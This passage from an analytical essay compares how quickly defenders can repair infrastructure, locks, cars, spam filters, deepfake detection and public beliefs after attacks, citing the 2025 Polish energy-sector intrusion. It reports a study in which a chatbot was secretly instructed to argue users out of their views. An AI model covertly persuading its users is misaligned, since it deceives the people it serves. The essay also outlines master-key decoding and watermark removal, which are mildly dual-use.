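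Pathogens also evolve. According to British data, two doses of the Pfizer vaccine gave about 65% protection against symptomatic infection with the omicron variant within a month, but only 9% after six months. Protection against severe illness held up much better. Billions of infections give a virus an enormous number of chances to mutate in a way that helps it spread, even though it can't study a vaccine as an attacker can study a patch. Still, the smallpox vaccine worked until doctors eradicated the disease in the 1970s, and measles vaccines have remained effective for more than 60 years.

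### Could biology come to favor defense?

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks attackers have the advantage in biology but that future technology could shift it. Clean air and good respirators are the best reason to think it could. They work without a genome sequence or a new trial for each virus, and they would already be in place on the day of an attack. A virus can change the proteins that antibodies recognize much more easily than it can evolve to pass through a filter. If these defenses also slow an outbreak's growth enough, vaccine makers get the months they need.

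Biological attackers also have less to gain than hackers. A criminal who breaks into a server can sell the data, but releasing a contagious pathogen earns no money and may infect the people who released it. Guerra's report adds that visible preparedness can deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed. The price of reading a human genome has fallen roughly a million-fold since the start of the century without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it would look the same before a first successful attack even if the risk were rising.

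Deployment is the weak point in the optimistic case. Turner recommends *differential technology development*, which means speeding up research that helps defenders more than attackers, and AI could well produce better sensors, lamps and vaccine designs. But somebody still has to install the equipment. Most of the buildings where people will meet in 2040 already exist, and their owners replace ventilation systems perhaps every 20 years. Portable filters and lamps could be installed much sooner, but almost nobody currently has that job.

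## Physical infrastructure: long-lived equipment and costly downtime

Power grids, water plants and factories depend on equipment that lasts for decades, and their owners lose money every hour it is stopped. Attackers can reach this equipment through the software that runs it or damage it directly with a rifle or a drone. Both weaknesses are hard to fix, so owners often rely on getting the equipment running again quickly.

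### Why plants patch slowly

An *industrial control system* usually runs a plant's machinery. Small, rugged computers called *controllers* read sensors, open valves and start motors, while staff monitor the machinery and give commands from ordinary computers, many running Windows. Updating a controller usually means restarting it, which can stop whatever it controls. A refinery may shut down for full maintenance only once every four or five years.

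The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, advises plants to install updates during planned maintenance. If a plant stops for maintenance every four years and patches come out at random times, patches wait two years on average. Hiring more people or writing patches faster would hardly shorten that wait, because it depends on the maintenance schedule. In the queue model of Cosandal and colleagues, the wait depends on spare capacity instead. Plants with a backup controller can update one controller while the other runs, but many plants have no backup.

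Safety rules add to the delay. Some controllers exist only to shut a boiler down when the pressure gets too high, and changing their software can mean repeating part of the safety assessment. Suppliers often have to approve even a routine Windows update before a plant can install it without losing support. Christopher (2025) notes in the SANS survey *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* that many industrial systems stay in use for decades, so a supplier may drop the product or go out of business long before the plant stops using it.

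In a 2024 survey of 150 executives by the security company TXOne, which Arghire summarized, 85% of organizations didn't patch regularly. As reasons, 48% blamed a lack of staff or expertise, 47% feared disruption, and 43% cited missing vendor support or patch testing. TXOne's *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026), based on 200 executives, found that 90% updated frequently. Industry can't have changed that much so quickly, so the answers probably depend on how TXOne asked the question. The 2026 report's figure for coverage is more useful, with only 24% of organizations having updates on more than 90% of their equipment. The report also found that 88% kept old equipment in service behind compensating controls.

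### Industrial flaws without a fix

The industrial security company Dragos reviews public warnings, or *advisories*, about flaws in control systems. According to its report *Launched* (2026), 25% of advisories in 2025 offered neither a patch nor any other way to reduce the risk. In several investigations, Dragos told a supplier that attackers were already using a flaw, then waited more than 90 days for a public warning while attacks continued elsewhere. Dragos has a commercial interest in reporting such gaps because it sells advice that fills them. However, 90 days is the customary disclosure period even for flaws that nobody is attacking.

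A patch may go uninstalled for years after its release. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) describes a scan for industrial controllers that anyone can reach over the internet. Among the Rockwell Automation MicroLogix 1400 controllers it found, nearly 200 still lacked a July 2021 patch for a flaw that lets an attacker read and change the values the controller works with. About 1,200 ran even older software with a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the controller. Owners who leave a controller open to the internet are probably more careless than most, so these figures describe the easiest targets rather than industry as a whole.

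A plant that can't patch needs an alternative. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, checked all 1,391 entries then on the US government's list of flaws under attack. They estimated that 65% could affect industrial sites, mostly because plants use the same operating systems, browsers and firewalls as everyone else. Only two entries were for software made specifically for industrial control. Suppliers gave a specific alternative to patching for only 13% of the flaws on the list. The team devised 252 alternatives for 198 flaws, most commonly separating networks so that an attacker can't reach the vulnerable machine. Analysts rated more than half of these separation measures highly effective, but they based their ratings on descriptions of the exploits, and nobody had yet tried the measures in a working plant.

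### The attack on Polish heat and power

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers sabotaged at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and attacked two plants that produce both heat and electricity. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national incident-response team, CERT Polska, reconstructs the attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

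The attacker started at a wind farm, whose remote-access device required a password but no second proof of identity. They then logged in to a mobile router and through it reached a private mobile network that the regional grid operator used to communicate with equipment at many sites. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other. One of those devices, a controller at the heating plant, was connected to the plant's control systems and still had its factory password.

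| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| December 18 | The attacker starts scanning the private mobile network |
| December 21 | The attacker scans the heating plant's own network |
| December 25 | The attacker connects to three Siemens controllers |
| December 29, about 5:30 a.m. | The attacker returns to the plant's network |
| About 7:00 a.m. | The steam turbine and a water treatment system stop |
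| About 7:30 a.m. | Staff begin restoring the controllers |
| About 10:10 a.m. | The attacker's last activity in the plant |

The attacker had stopped the Siemens controllers and set passwords to keep staff from restarting them. Maintenance was under way that morning, so the staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake. They reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers kept their heat and electricity, even though the attacker remained in the network for more than two and a half hours after repairs began. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how the attacker had got in.

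Patches alone would probably not have prevented this. CERT Polska couldn't establish how the attacker got the router's password, or whether they had used a software flaw there. The plant was open to attack because of a factory password and a network without internal barriers. Changing a password takes almost no effort, but somebody has to know that the controller exists and still has the factory password. The network was easier to fix, because its operator can isolate every device from the others with a central setting, which is close to central control of the fix. CERT Polska found that many Polish organizations had also left such networks without internal barriers.

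The wind and solar farms suffered more permanent damage. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes how the attacker logged in to Hitachi controllers with a default account and installed corrupted software that made them restart endlessly. Newer versions of the controllers could reject software without a valid signature, but no owner had turned this feature on. Operators lost remote contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity.

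### Keeping plants running without a patch

Separating networks protects a plant only as well as its owners maintain the separation. Plants add connections for suppliers, remote staff and cloud services, and each one can let attackers bypass it. Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of its assessments. Dragos's customers may not be typical, but half of the incidents in Christopher's survey involved unauthorized access from outside.

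Manual operation is the next line of defense. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the devices that let operators control substations remotely. Crews drove to the substations and restored power to every customer by hand within about six hours. The companies then had to run parts of their networks manually for months. Manual operation worked because the old switches still had manual controls and the companies had people who could use them. A utility that has automated its substations and cut its crews may not be able to do the same.

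Backups did the same job at the Polish plant. In Christopher's survey, 66% of respondents had backup or recovery procedures for industrial systems, but only a third tested or simulated recovery. After containing an incident, 37% of the affected organizations had fully recovered within a day, while 19% took more than a month. These recovery figures come from only about 73 organizations, 22% of the 330 respondents. Sites under mandatory security rules had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. Perhaps the rules make owners prepare, or perhaps the owners who must follow them are larger and richer.

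### Locks that everyone would have to replace

Physical locks show how hard a flaw can be to fix when there is no software to update. In many apartment blocks and offices, each tenant's key opens one door and a master key opens all of them. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out the master key from one tenant's key and its lock. If a key has six cuts, each at one of ten depths, there are a million possible keys. But each position in the lock accepts both the tenant's depth and the master's, so an attacker can test one position at a time while keeping the other five cuts the same as on the tenant's key. That takes at most 54 attempts (nine other depths at each of six positions).

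Shevlane and Dafoe quote Blaze's conclusion that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. An owner who gave them up would lose their convenience and have to pay a locksmith to change the lock on every door. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible for publishing his findings. Burglars could use the information at once, but most building owners could do little with it.

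Electronic locks make repairs cheaper, but the repairs still have to be done door by door. In September 2022, researchers told the lock maker dormakaba about flaws that let them open its Saflok hotel locks, which were on more than 3 million doors in some 13,000 properties. Upgrades began in November 2023 and required staff to visit each door with a handheld device and issue new key cards. By March 2024, hotels had updated or replaced only about 36% of the locks, so the researchers kept the details of the attack private even after announcing it.

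### Drones against large sites

An oil refinery is fixed in place, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a drone can strike any of many points on a large site from almost any direction, so defenders can't simply block its path. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities and temporarily halted about half of the country's production. Reported drone sightings alone closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day in December 2018 and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 passengers.

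When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020, there was no cheap defense against drones. The cost of defense has since fallen, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. Estimates usually put the price of a Russian Shahed-type attack drone between $20,000 and $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. Ukraine now also uses small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and hits half the time, destroying an attack drone costs $6,000 on average, much less than the price of the attack drone.

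But the interceptor is only part of the cost of defending a site, which also needs a way to detect the drone and a trained crew within reach at any hour. The United States has about 55,000 transmission substations. If a detector and crew cost $500,000 a year for each one, guarding them all would cost $27.5 billion a year, and an attacker would still need to get only one drone through. US law also generally forbids site owners to jam or shoot down drones in peacetime.

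Defenders can guard some sites more heavily than others. In 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a federal analysis finding that the loss of nine critical substations on a hot summer day could black out most of the United States. Walls, roofs and permanent guards may be worth the money at those sites. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around some of its transformers. A shelter that stops small drones is similar to a software patch, but builders have to construct each one separately and leave room for the equipment to cool.

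### Transformers that take years to replace

A large power transformer changes the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission. It can weigh as much as 400 tons, and manufacturers usually build each one for a particular site. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that buyers in the second quarter of 2025 waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. Factories were already struggling to keep up with ordinary demand, so an attack on several sites could make the wait longer.

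Utilities can shorten the wait by keeping or sharing spares. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners trucked three specially designed transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week. A utility with spares like these could recover in days from damage that would otherwise take more than two years to repair, if the spares suit the site and there are enough to replace the transformers the attacker destroyed.

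Spare capacity on the grid also gives utilities time to repair damage. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, although repairs took 27 days.

Restoration time can matter more than how often attacks succeed. If attackers stop a plant once every ten years and staff restore it in a day, the plant is down for an average of about two and a half hours a year. If another site loses a transformer only once a century, but has no spare, cannot reroute power and must wait 128 weeks for a replacement, it is down for an average of about nine days a year.

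### Cars in the workshop and over the air

Carmakers use both physical repairs and remote updates, so the two methods can be compared directly. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to the owners, who must book a repair and bring in the car. In the United States, about a quarter of recalled cars never get the repair. Recalls of Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal fragments at the driver, began in 2008, and millions of cars still had the dangerous part more than 15 years later.

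In 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet from miles away. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed owners a USB stick with the new software, which they could plug in themselves or take to a dealer. The mobile carrier Sprint also blocked the route the researchers had used, which could protect all the cars on its network within days, without waiting for each owner to install the patch.

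Cars that update themselves over a mobile connection can be patched more like ordinary software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to improve Autopilot's checks on whether the driver was paying attention. It sent the fix remotely, so few owners had to go to a workshop. Four months later, US regulators opened an inquiry into whether the fix was good enough, after Tesla reported 20 more crashes involving cars that already had it. Fixing nearly every car is much better than fixing three-quarters of them, but regulators still had to learn from real crashes whether the fix worked.

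Remote updates can also cause accidents. In October 2025, an update made some Jeep plug-in hybrids lose power on the road. Plant owners have similar reasons to distrust remote updates, and the attacker in the Polish incident installed corrupted software on controllers through their ordinary update function. Remote updates also can't fix a worn brake or a badly made airbag.

### Standard parts and shared passwords

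Standard equipment is easier to repair, because one spare fits many sites and crews already know how it works. Standardization also lets attackers reuse their work. The Polish wind and solar farms all used the same family of Moxa devices to connect older equipment to a network, and all the devices had default passwords. The attacker reset every device they could reach and changed its address so that nobody could connect to it. They appear to have automated the same steps at the heating plant.

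But a different password was enough to protect some computers at the farms. The attacker knew the default password for the operators' Windows machines and used it to wipe their files. Where somebody had chosen a different password, the attacker tried to guess it, failed, and left the machine undamaged. Owners could therefore keep identical equipment and still make an attack harder to repeat by giving every device its own password. By contrast, the custom designs of transformers make spares scarce without making the transformers any harder to shoot.

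### Whether owners can tolerate slow repair

Slow patching would matter less if attackers seldom used industrial flaws. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) found that attackers had a confirmed working exploit for only 29 of 2,203 serious industrial flaws from 2024 and 2025, or 1.3%. Dragos judged that 3% of the flaws it reviewed needed immediate action, that 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or a compensating control, and that the rest weren't worth fixing. If these estimates are even roughly right, shutting down a factory to install every patch would be a poor use of money.

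Sabotage also takes work that is hard to reuse. An intruder who wants to do more than switch things off has to learn how a particular plant operates. The Polish attacker spent a week exploring the heating plant's network and still failed to connect to some of its motor controls, apparently because they had missed a detail. Someone attacking a substation with a rifle has to go there, can hit only one site at a time and risks prison.

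The low number of weaponized flaws understates the risk, because it leaves out attacks that need no flaw. Most of the damage in Poland came through default passwords. Ransomware gangs can also stop a plant without understanding how it works. If they encrypt the Windows computers that staff use to monitor and control it, the plant may have to stop even though its machinery still works. Dragos counted 3,300 industrial organizations hit by ransomware in 2025. TXOne's respondents traced 96% of their industrial incidents to a breach of ordinary office systems. AI agents can already attack such systems in large numbers, as the PaperCut campaign showed. Palo Alto Networks, which sells filters for plants, reports in *Protecting OT Environments from Frontier AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) that most plants still take months to patch. A plant that attackers can reach from the internet is therefore exposed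 for nearly all of that time.

Drones have weakened the argument that physical attacks are hard to copy, since a government can build thousands of them and send them to many sites in one night. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system repeatedly since October 2022, and Ukrainian crews have kept restoring electricity, often within hours or days, using their own spare parts and equipment donated from abroad. But Russia could strike the same substation again after each repair, and between March and May 2024 Ukraine lost about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, far more than its crews could rebuild before the next winter.

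## Information ecosystems: filters can be updated, beliefs cannot

Damage to people's beliefs is harder to repair than damage to a substation, partly because it is often unclear what has failed. At a substation, crews can see which transformers need replacing. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message, supposedly from the company's finance chief, about a confidential payment. The employee suspected a scam, but sent the criminals about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fakes made to look and sound like the finance chief and other colleagues.

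Arup could have fixed several things, and some are much easier to fix than others.

| What the attacker exploits | Example | Change that blocks the attack | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel | Spam sent to millions of people | A filter update | A few email providers |
| The account | A stolen password | A login that works only on the genuine site | The provider, then each user |
| The file | A forged video | Proof of where the file came from | Makers of cameras, AI models and apps, together |
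| The reader's judgment | A false or slanted claim | None that is permanent | Each reader |

Defenders can protect accounts from phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) by patching the login, without making people harder to fool. A *security key* is a small device that proves who is logging in, and its response works only for the web address that requested it. A response given to a fake site is therefore useless on the real one, even if the victim is completely fooled. Google began requiring these keys for its staff in 2017, and said a year later that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing.

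### Email spam

Spam filtering is the clearest success for defenders. Google reports that Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users (*Email scams surge over the holiday*) and blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day (*Email that keeps your private information safe*). Google says it stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If so, at most about 14 million bad messages get through each day, or one per user every six months. Many people would say they see more than that, and Google can count a missed message only if somebody later identifies it as spam.

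Google's spam filter weighs the sender's record, the links, the wording and whether the message really came from the address it shows. People who press "report spam" give Google new examples to train it on. Google can easily test a new filter on messages that people have already sorted, then switch it on for everyone at once. Mistakes are easy to undo because a wrongly blocked message usually sits in the spam folder, where its recipient can find it.

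Attackers change what they send so often that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, according to Google. AI has helped Gmail's filter keep up. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that Google credits a language model trained on spam and phishing with blocking 20% more spam and reviewing 1,000 times as many user reports each day. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. This is encouraging, but people don't report scams they fail to recognize, so better-written scams would also reduce the number of reports.

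Scams have become better written. The security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025, with spammers using it mostly to polish the language. Bad spelling is no longer much of a clue, but a filter can still check the sender's record and the links.

AI helps attackers more with messages written for one person than with mass mailings. Heiding and colleagues (2024) had AI models look up 101 volunteers online and write each of them a phishing message. The click rate was 54%, the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. A mass mailing gives a filter thousands of similar messages to learn from, but a single note to an accountant, sent from a supplier's hijacked account and containing no link, gives it almost nothing to learn from. The FBI counted $2.8 billion in reported losses from this kind of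 business email fraud in 2024, though it is unclear how much of it involved AI. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that scams using AI-generated content are well documented but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited.

### Detecting fakes by inspection

Defenders can examine pictures, voices and videos for signs of forgery. Developers train a detector on large sets of real and fake files to tell them apart by small traces, such as odd textures around a face. Researchers usually report the detector's *AUC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real file. Random guessing has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 100%.

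Detectors do well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on and poorly on new ones. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking in public, and mixed them with 271 real clips. Nine leading detectors that had scored between 76% and 94% on an earlier collection of altered faces scored between 44% and 70% on the new clips. On clips from commercial generators, one detector's AUC was 35%, so it tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

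Human viewers recognized 52.6% of the fakes, which the paper calls near chance. They labeled only 24% of the real videos as fake, so they could still see some difference. They did better on two other collections, catching 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes. The clips had no sound, and longer videos with voices might have been easier to recognize as fake.

All nine detectors had learned from a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so retraining them on newer clips would probably help until the next generator came out. Retraining doesn't solve the loss of quality that files can suffer on the way to the viewer. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, most of them political fakes. The best academic or government detector reached an AUC of 75% on images and 74% on videos. Paid tools generally did better.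 Most of the images were low resolution, probably because platforms shrink and compress uploads, which removes the fine detail that detectors rely on. Results were similar on a larger collection of fakes shared in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on it, leaving them close to guessing, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

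Even a 90% detection rate would not be enough for automatic removal. Suppose one in 1,000 uploaded videos is a harmful fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real videos. Out of 100,000 uploads, it would flag 90 fakes and 4,995 real videos, so fewer than 2% of the flagged videos would be fake. The detector may still be useful for choosing which videos a person should look at first.

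The same arithmetic applies to spam filters, but they have better data because Google's users label spam every day, while viewers who can barely recognize a fake video can't label videos reliably. A forger also has to get past a detector rather than find a hole in a program, and a forger with a copy of the detector can keep generating versions until one passes. Lin and colleagues add that many misleading pictures involve no AI. An AI detector can't catch a photograph that has only been cropped or given a false caption, and if a platform labels only the fakes it detects, people may trust everything else.

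### Proving where a file came from

The alternative is to mark files at creation. One of the two methods in use, *Content Credentials*, is an industry standard that relies on digital signatures. A camera or editing program records how it made or changed the picture, computes a hash of the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later changes the picture without recording the change, the hash no longer matches. The check is quick and gives a definite answer, so it is much closer to a verifiable software fix than a detector's score is.

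The signature proves which device or company signed the file, but not that the caption is true or that the scene wasn't staged. Signing devices can also have flaws. In September 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera could be made to sign a picture that didn't come from a genuine, credentialed shot. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates, a central fix like those software makers use.

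A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the content. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to an image's pixels that people can't see but Google's software can find, and the pattern is meant to survive cropping and compression. By November 2025 Google had marked more than 20 billion items with it. A watermark can confirm that a picture came from AI, but it identifies the output of only one company's models, so an unmarked picture could still be AI-generated.

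People can remove both signed records and watermarks. A screenshot doesn't include the signed record, and many platforms strip it during upload. Watermarks take more work to remove, but in 2025 researchers at the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, a tool that distorts the parts of an image where a watermark has to be embedded. It needs no access to the detector, and it cut the detection rate to 43% for the most robust of the seven watermarks they tested. A forger can also avoid watermarks by using a downloadable model that doesn't add them, or by deleting the watermarking step from one that does.

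Platforms have been slow to show these marks to users. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything, and they had to open the description to see it. That autumn the publication Indicator posted about 500 AI-made images and videos across several platforms and found that only about 30% received a correct label.

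Web encryption spread partly because browsers could eventually warn people about the few sites without it. A similar warning on unsigned pictures would be useless today, because nearly every genuine picture is unsigned. Makers of phones, cameras, editing programs and social apps would all have to adopt a signing standard first, and each gains little by adopting it early, as with IPv6. Signing can still help much sooner where one organization controls both the signing and the checking, such as a news agency verifying pictures from its own photographers.

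### How quickly corrections arrive

Most false claims don't rely on forgery, so defenders have to persuade readers that the claims are wrong, and they usually start late. The best-studied system for doing this is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write short corrections to posts, and other users rate them. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful.

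According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, a Community Note on X takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. No note ever appeared on 91% of the posts for which somebody proposed one. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found a median of 10.4 hours before the first note was written and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. About 88% of the notes never got a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes written later are less likely to be accepted, and take longer to be accepted when they are.

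Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated how much notes reduce the spread of posts, using about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes. They compared each post that received a note with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of posts without notes whose spread had matched it up to that moment. After a note appeared, a post got about 46% fewer reposts and about 14% fewer views than its control, but over a post's whole life the reductions were only about 11% and 6%.

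Dividing 11 by 46 suggests that roughly a quarter of reposts happened after the note. If the effect had been the same from the first minute, a note would have prevented about four times as many reposts. Speed therefore matters as it does with patches, but a late note has no comparable second wave of victims to protect, because most of a post's audience arrives before the correction. With PHP2Shell, most attacks came after the patch.

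Professional fact-checkers are no faster. A 2016 study of Twitter found that links to fact-checks appeared 10 to 20 hours after links to the false stories. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that replies in which ordinary users checked a post's claims arrived after a median of six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for the first Community Note. But nobody has vetted those replies, and a reader may never scroll down to them.

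X began testing AI note-writers in 2025. AI could write notes almost immediately, but people still rate them. For the health posts, writing notes instantly would cut the typical delay from about 18 hours to about seven, and raters would have more notes to rate. AI has moved the bottleneck for software patches in the same way.

### What corrections undo

Corrections do change beliefs. Porter and Wood (2021) ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, in which people read false claims with or without a fact-check. The fact-checks reduced false belief by an average of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The evidence has not supported earlier fears that corrections usually strengthen the false belief.

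However, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) reviewed 32 studies and found that misinformation continued to influence people's thinking after a correction. For example, a person may accept that a warehouse fire had nothing to do with careless storage and still think the owner is careless. Corrections can also change people's factual beliefs without changing their loyalties. When Nyhan and colleagues showed Americans corrections of Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 campaign, even his supporters became more accurate about the facts, but their opinion of him barely changed.

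Correcting a false claim doesn't protect readers against the next version of it. Readers can also forget the correction or hear the original claim again from a friend, whereas a patched program rejects the same exploit every time. Corrections are therefore compensating controls, which reduce the risk without fixing the underlying vulnerability.

### Chatbots that argue

AI can also try to change opinions through conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated.

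Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Coaching them against the AI didn't significantly improve their results. In another experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus they could give away, and AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

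AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information, which weakens any defense that depends on readers noticing.

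When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a long political discussion, which most people seldom have with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built, first for four weeks without any persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive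 conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no vote for a monthly payment of $1,500, those shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one can't be distinguished from zero. The hidden version had few chances to work because the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. People who saw it more often were no more persuaded.

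The tenfold gap is partly due to timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. If it faded as much as the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues tracked, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after several months, close to the hidden chatbot's result. Both experiments therefore suggest that occasional exposure causes small lasting changes. Neither tested how far a company could sway people by changing its model more deeply, in an app they had trusted for years. Velez and colleagues warn that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

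Users whose chatbot had been secretly instructed to persuade them were somewhat more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. Outsiders could look for such instructions by sending a chatbot the same questions every week and comparing the answers. A company could then remove the instruction for every user at once, but it may not be possible to reverse the opinions the instruction changed.

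Persuasive AI can also help defenders. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. This approach, too, requires people to take part in a conversation.

### The Russian and Iranian operations

Governments that want to influence opinion have to reach people. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had closed ChatGPT accounts behind two campaigns, which it describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One was Russian and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The other, which OpenAI traced to Iran, focused on the war between the United States and Iran.

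OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns from 1 to 6, and few rise above 2. It gave a Russian campaign a 5 and an Iranian one a 4, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). Both got their stories into organizations that people already trusted. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

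The Russian group ran a fake research center with real employees in Latin America, who apparently didn't know who they were working for. It also spread a forged recording of a Bolivian water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools there to hold events about a divisive Ukrainian nationalist, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Polish media covered one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban on the nationalist's supporters.

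These ratings measure reach, and nobody has shown how many people changed their minds. The operators also had reason to exaggerate in reports to their bosses, and OpenAI found that they had claimed credit for events they didn't cause. OpenAI can see only campaigns that use its own models. Still, the comparison within the Iranian campaign is informative, since the same people with the same tools got much wider reach through editors than through fake accounts.

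AI did less than the headlines imply. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, which helped OpenAI catch them. The Iranians gained more, because it gave them English good enough for editors to publish. OpenAI could close their accounts but not withdraw what they had published. The Middle East Monitor has taken down the fake authors' pages, but posts in the community section of the American site Daily Kos were still up when NPR reported the story. Verifying new writers' identities would have stopped most of this, but each outlet has to adopt that rule separately.

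### Who decides that a claim is fixed

Developers can check a software patch by rerunning the exploit, but corrections to information have no comparable test because people disagree about what is correct. For example, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made in February 2021 and stopped in May, when a possible laboratory leak had come under serious investigation. Whatever the virus's origin, it is hard to know how much useful discussion the policy prevented.

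Community Notes uses agreement between raters who usually disagree as a proxy for accuracy. This makes it hard for one side to take over, but accurate notes on divisive subjects may never appear, which is a particular problem during elections. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* cites research that found that the more polarizing a post is, the less likely an accurate note is to be rated helpful.

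Many claims are easy to verify, such as the date of an election or the contents of a water company's announcement. Ordinary people also judge accuracy better than critics expect. Allen and colleagues (2021) found that when small, politically balanced groups of Americans rated the accuracy of news stories, they agreed with professional fact-checkers about as much as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Defenders can also judge conduct instead of opinions. OpenAI did not have to decide whether the Iranian articles were right about the war, because their authors didn't exist. But this approach does nothing about a real person who sincerely repeats something false.

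### Central control over speech

Central control helps defenders when they agree on what counts as an attack. But if one company or ministry could correct every copy of a false claim, it could also suppress a true one. People usually notice a bad central software update quickly, as they did when one from CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, but they may never notice that a claim has disappeared.

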